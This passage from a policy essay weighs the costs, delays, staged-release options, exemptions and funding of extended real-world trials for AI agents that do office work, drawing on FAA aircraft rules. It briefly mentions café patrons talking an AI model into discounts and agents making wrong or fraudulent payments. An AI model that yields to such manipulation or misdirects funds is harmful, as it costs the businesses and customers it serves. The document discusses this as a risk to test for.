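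But few office tasks are as demanding as reproducing a research paper. An office could run its own invoices through an agent repeatedly for a small fraction of $63,620. The high price of some benchmarks is therefore no reason to skip short tests.

Spending more on computing does not reliably buy better results. Hugging Face reports that, on one set of web tasks, an agent that cost $1,577 to test got 40 per cent right, while another that cost $171 got 42 per cent. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on long AI research tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at about $90 per task and GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. Where extra computing does help, a developer could put an agent with a generous budget through the trial and then sell a version with a smaller one. The verdict should therefore state the agent's spending limit per task.

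### When a trial would save money

The FAA's calculation can be adapted to agents if it includes the chance that the fault exists. Suppose a typical serious fault costs each customer $1,000 to fix, and the small trial has a 70 per cent chance of finding it. With 1,000 customers, the trial saves an average of $700,000 if the fault exists, so it pays for itself if the chance of such a fault is above 9 per cent. With 100 customers, the chance would have to be above 91 per cent.

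The 70 per cent figure comes from a jet's pitot probe and is only a placeholder, because nobody has measured how often agent trials find such faults. But the number of customers matters so much that a trial could be clearly worth the money for a popular product and a waste of it for a rarely used one.

### The cost of delay

An agent can complete 300 hours in 12.5 days if it runs day and night, or in 7.5 weeks if it runs 40 hours a week. Replayed invoices can be processed at any hour, but a live trial will take closer to 7.5 weeks because clerks and suppliers answer during working hours. The trial in the accounts office takes twelve weeks, although the agent is active for only 300 hours, because it has to include three month-ends.

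In 2026, a leading model stayed current for about twelve weeks. *Beyond Final Scores* generally used each developer's latest model when the study began, and included GPT-5.5 in tests that ran from June to 10 July. *Video2World* included GPT-6 Astra by October, and OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, so GPT-5.5 had two successors in less than six months. If a developer waited until a model was finished and then ran a twelve-week trial, the next model could be ready at about the same time as the results.

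This delay costs the developer the extra profit the new version would have earned over the old one. In the small case, twelve weeks of delay cost more than the trial if the new version would have brought in over $5,300 a week in extra profit. In the large case, the figure is about $470,000 a week. Delay is therefore likely to be the largest cost for a successful product. Customers also lose out because they keep using the older version. At Andon Labs' café, a twelve-week wait would have given patrons more time to talk the old model into discounts.

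Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a delay of similar length for a different purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for AI legislation, including testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen.

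This wait would not stop a developer from selling the model, so it is not a precedent for holding back a product. But the developer could use the time for a trial, as long as the agent did ordinary office work and not AI research. A 300-hour trial run continuously would fit into 14 days, with a day and a half left to grade the results. A live trial of 7.5 weeks would fit into 60 days, and one of 12 weeks into 90.

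Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The company says the delay helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. So a leading developer can afford to wait for weeks and use the time productively. But Anthropic had just raised $81 billion on the stock market, and a start-up with six months of cash could less easily afford such a delay.

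### Shortening the delay

The FAA lets manufacturers count some compliance flying towards the function and reliability hours, and an agent developer could save time in a similar way. Suppose the trial needs 300 hours and the developer's other tests take four weeks. During those weeks, the developer's own accounts staff use the finished agent for routine work and log its failures, and 150 of those hours count towards the trial. The other 150 hours take 3.75 weeks in outside offices, so the trial delays the release by 3.75 weeks instead of 7.5.

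Internal hours should count only if the agent is already the version customers will get, so the developer should first run the short tests most likely to force a change.

Part of the trial could also continue after release. If the trial agents start four weeks before any customer's agent, they will always have four more weeks of notes. When one of them goes wrong in its tenth week, the developer has about four weeks to warn customers. This would work for slow faults that a customer can correct by checking the notes, but not for a fault that could make an agent send a large payment to the wrong account on its first day.

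### Staged release and monitoring

A developer could skip the trial, release the agent to a few customers first and watch what happens. This brings in money sooner and can provide far more exposure. Suppose a developer with 10,000 customers releases the agent to 1 per cent of them, and each of these 100 offices processes 500 invoices in twelve weeks. The agent handles 50,000 invoices, so a fault that affects one invoice in 20,000 has a 92 per cent chance of appearing at least once. A trial in 20 similar offices would cover 10,000 invoices and have a 39 per cent chance of revealing the fault.

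But the developer also has to learn of the fault. In a trial, people grade the work, while ordinary customers may not notice a mistake, or may correct it without telling anyone. If the developer hears about only one failure in ten, the staged release has a 22 per cent chance of revealing the fault, which is lower than the trial's chance.

Staged release also shifts costs to customers. In the trial budget, the developer pays for corrections and keeps a reserve for losses, but in an ordinary staged release the first 100 customers bear these costs unless their contracts provide otherwise, and some may not know they are first. Their combined losses are still much smaller than if 10,000 customers all received the fault at once. If the developer tells the first customers they are first, pays for mistakes and has experts grade a random sample of the work, a staged release becomes very close to an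 extended trial, and is probably the cheapest way to run one. Like any live trial, it should start with limited permissions.

Monitoring after release is cheap only if it covers a small part of the work. Suppose each of the 10,000 customers uses $1,000 of computing a month, and evaluation adds 10 to 15 per cent. Checking every task would then cost the developer $1 million to $1.5 million a month while the product was on sale. Checking one task in 100 would cost $10,000 to $15,000 a month. That sample would be large enough to show when a common fault becomes more common, but too small to catch a rare payment to a fraudster.

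### Who should be exempt

Two commenters on the FAA's proposal argued that the requirement should depend on an aircraft's performance and its kinds of operation, not its engine type. The FAA replied that it would be difficult to choose the testing by kind of operation.

A simpler test is to look at the agent's permissions. Anyone with the list of tools can see whether the agent can send money, delete records or write to outsiders. An agent that only drafts text for someone who would read it closely anyway could be exempt from the trial. So could one that keeps nothing between tasks and makes only small, reversible changes, because short tests cover most of what could go wrong. The exemption should end when a customer gives the agent a new permission. A person's approval should count only if there is some check that the person still reads what they approve.

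Company size would be a poor basis for exempting agents from trials, much as weight was a poor basis for exempting jets, because three people can build an agent that pays invoices for thousands of offices. The number of customers is a better basis, but only if the worst likely error is small, since an agent used in five hospitals could do more harm than one that sorts photographs for a million people.

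### Who should pay

The developer should normally pay, since it profits from the agent and can fix its faults. But testers chosen by the developer would have a reason to please it, so an independent body could collect the fee and choose both the testers and the offices that host the trial. The offices should get free use of the agent during the trial and full compensation for its mistakes, since their staff and suppliers take on the risk.

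There may not be enough testers. Hugging Face argues that universities, government AI safety institutes and journalists trying to test leading agents now run out of money before they reach technical limits. METR measures some models late, or not at all, because its capacity is limited, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. If a trial became mandatory before there were enough of these testers, a four-week wait for one would roughly double the 3.75-week delay.

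Small developers would find the cost hardest to bear. The FAA found that its requirement would not significantly affect small companies, because the cost was small and one-time. The cost of agent trials would recur if every new model needed one. With a new model every twelve weeks, a developer would pay for about four small trials a year, or roughly $254,000. That is half the revenue of a company with sales of $500,000, and about 0.5 per cent for one with sales of $50 million. Many small developers also build on another company's model, so they don't decide when that model changes.

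Developers would need fewer trials if providers kept old models available for longer. A provider could also run a large trial of each new model and share the full records. A small developer would then need to test only its own tools and instructions, in a short live run. The provider's results would not fully apply to an agent with different tools, but the small developer could use them to decide what to check.

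### Whether to require a trial

The best argument for requiring trials is that a developer who waits alone loses customers to those who don't. The Straits Times attributes the gap between the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends and the 14 days that Anthropic adopted to commercial pressure. A rule would make competitors wait too. It would also protect suppliers and other outsiders, whose losses a developer can ignore when deciding whether a trial is worth the money.

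However, a requirement could keep small companies out of the market and hold back versions that are safer than the ones they replace. Foreign competition is also a more serious objection for AI agents than it was for aircraft. When a commenter warned that the new rule would give foreign aircraft makers an advantage, the FAA could answer that European and other authorities had similar requirements. There are no comparable national rules requiring extended trials of agents.

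Nobody yet knows how many serious faults such trials would find, so a requirement for every agent would be hard to justify. A narrower rule could cover agents that can move money, delete records or write to outsiders without a person's approval, and that have enough customers for a shared fault to do a lot of damage. It could allow a staged release with compensation and independent grading instead of a separate trial. It should make developers publish what each trial cost and which faults it found that short tests had missed. After a few dozen trials, a regulator could estimate q from real cases, which the FAA never did for small jets.
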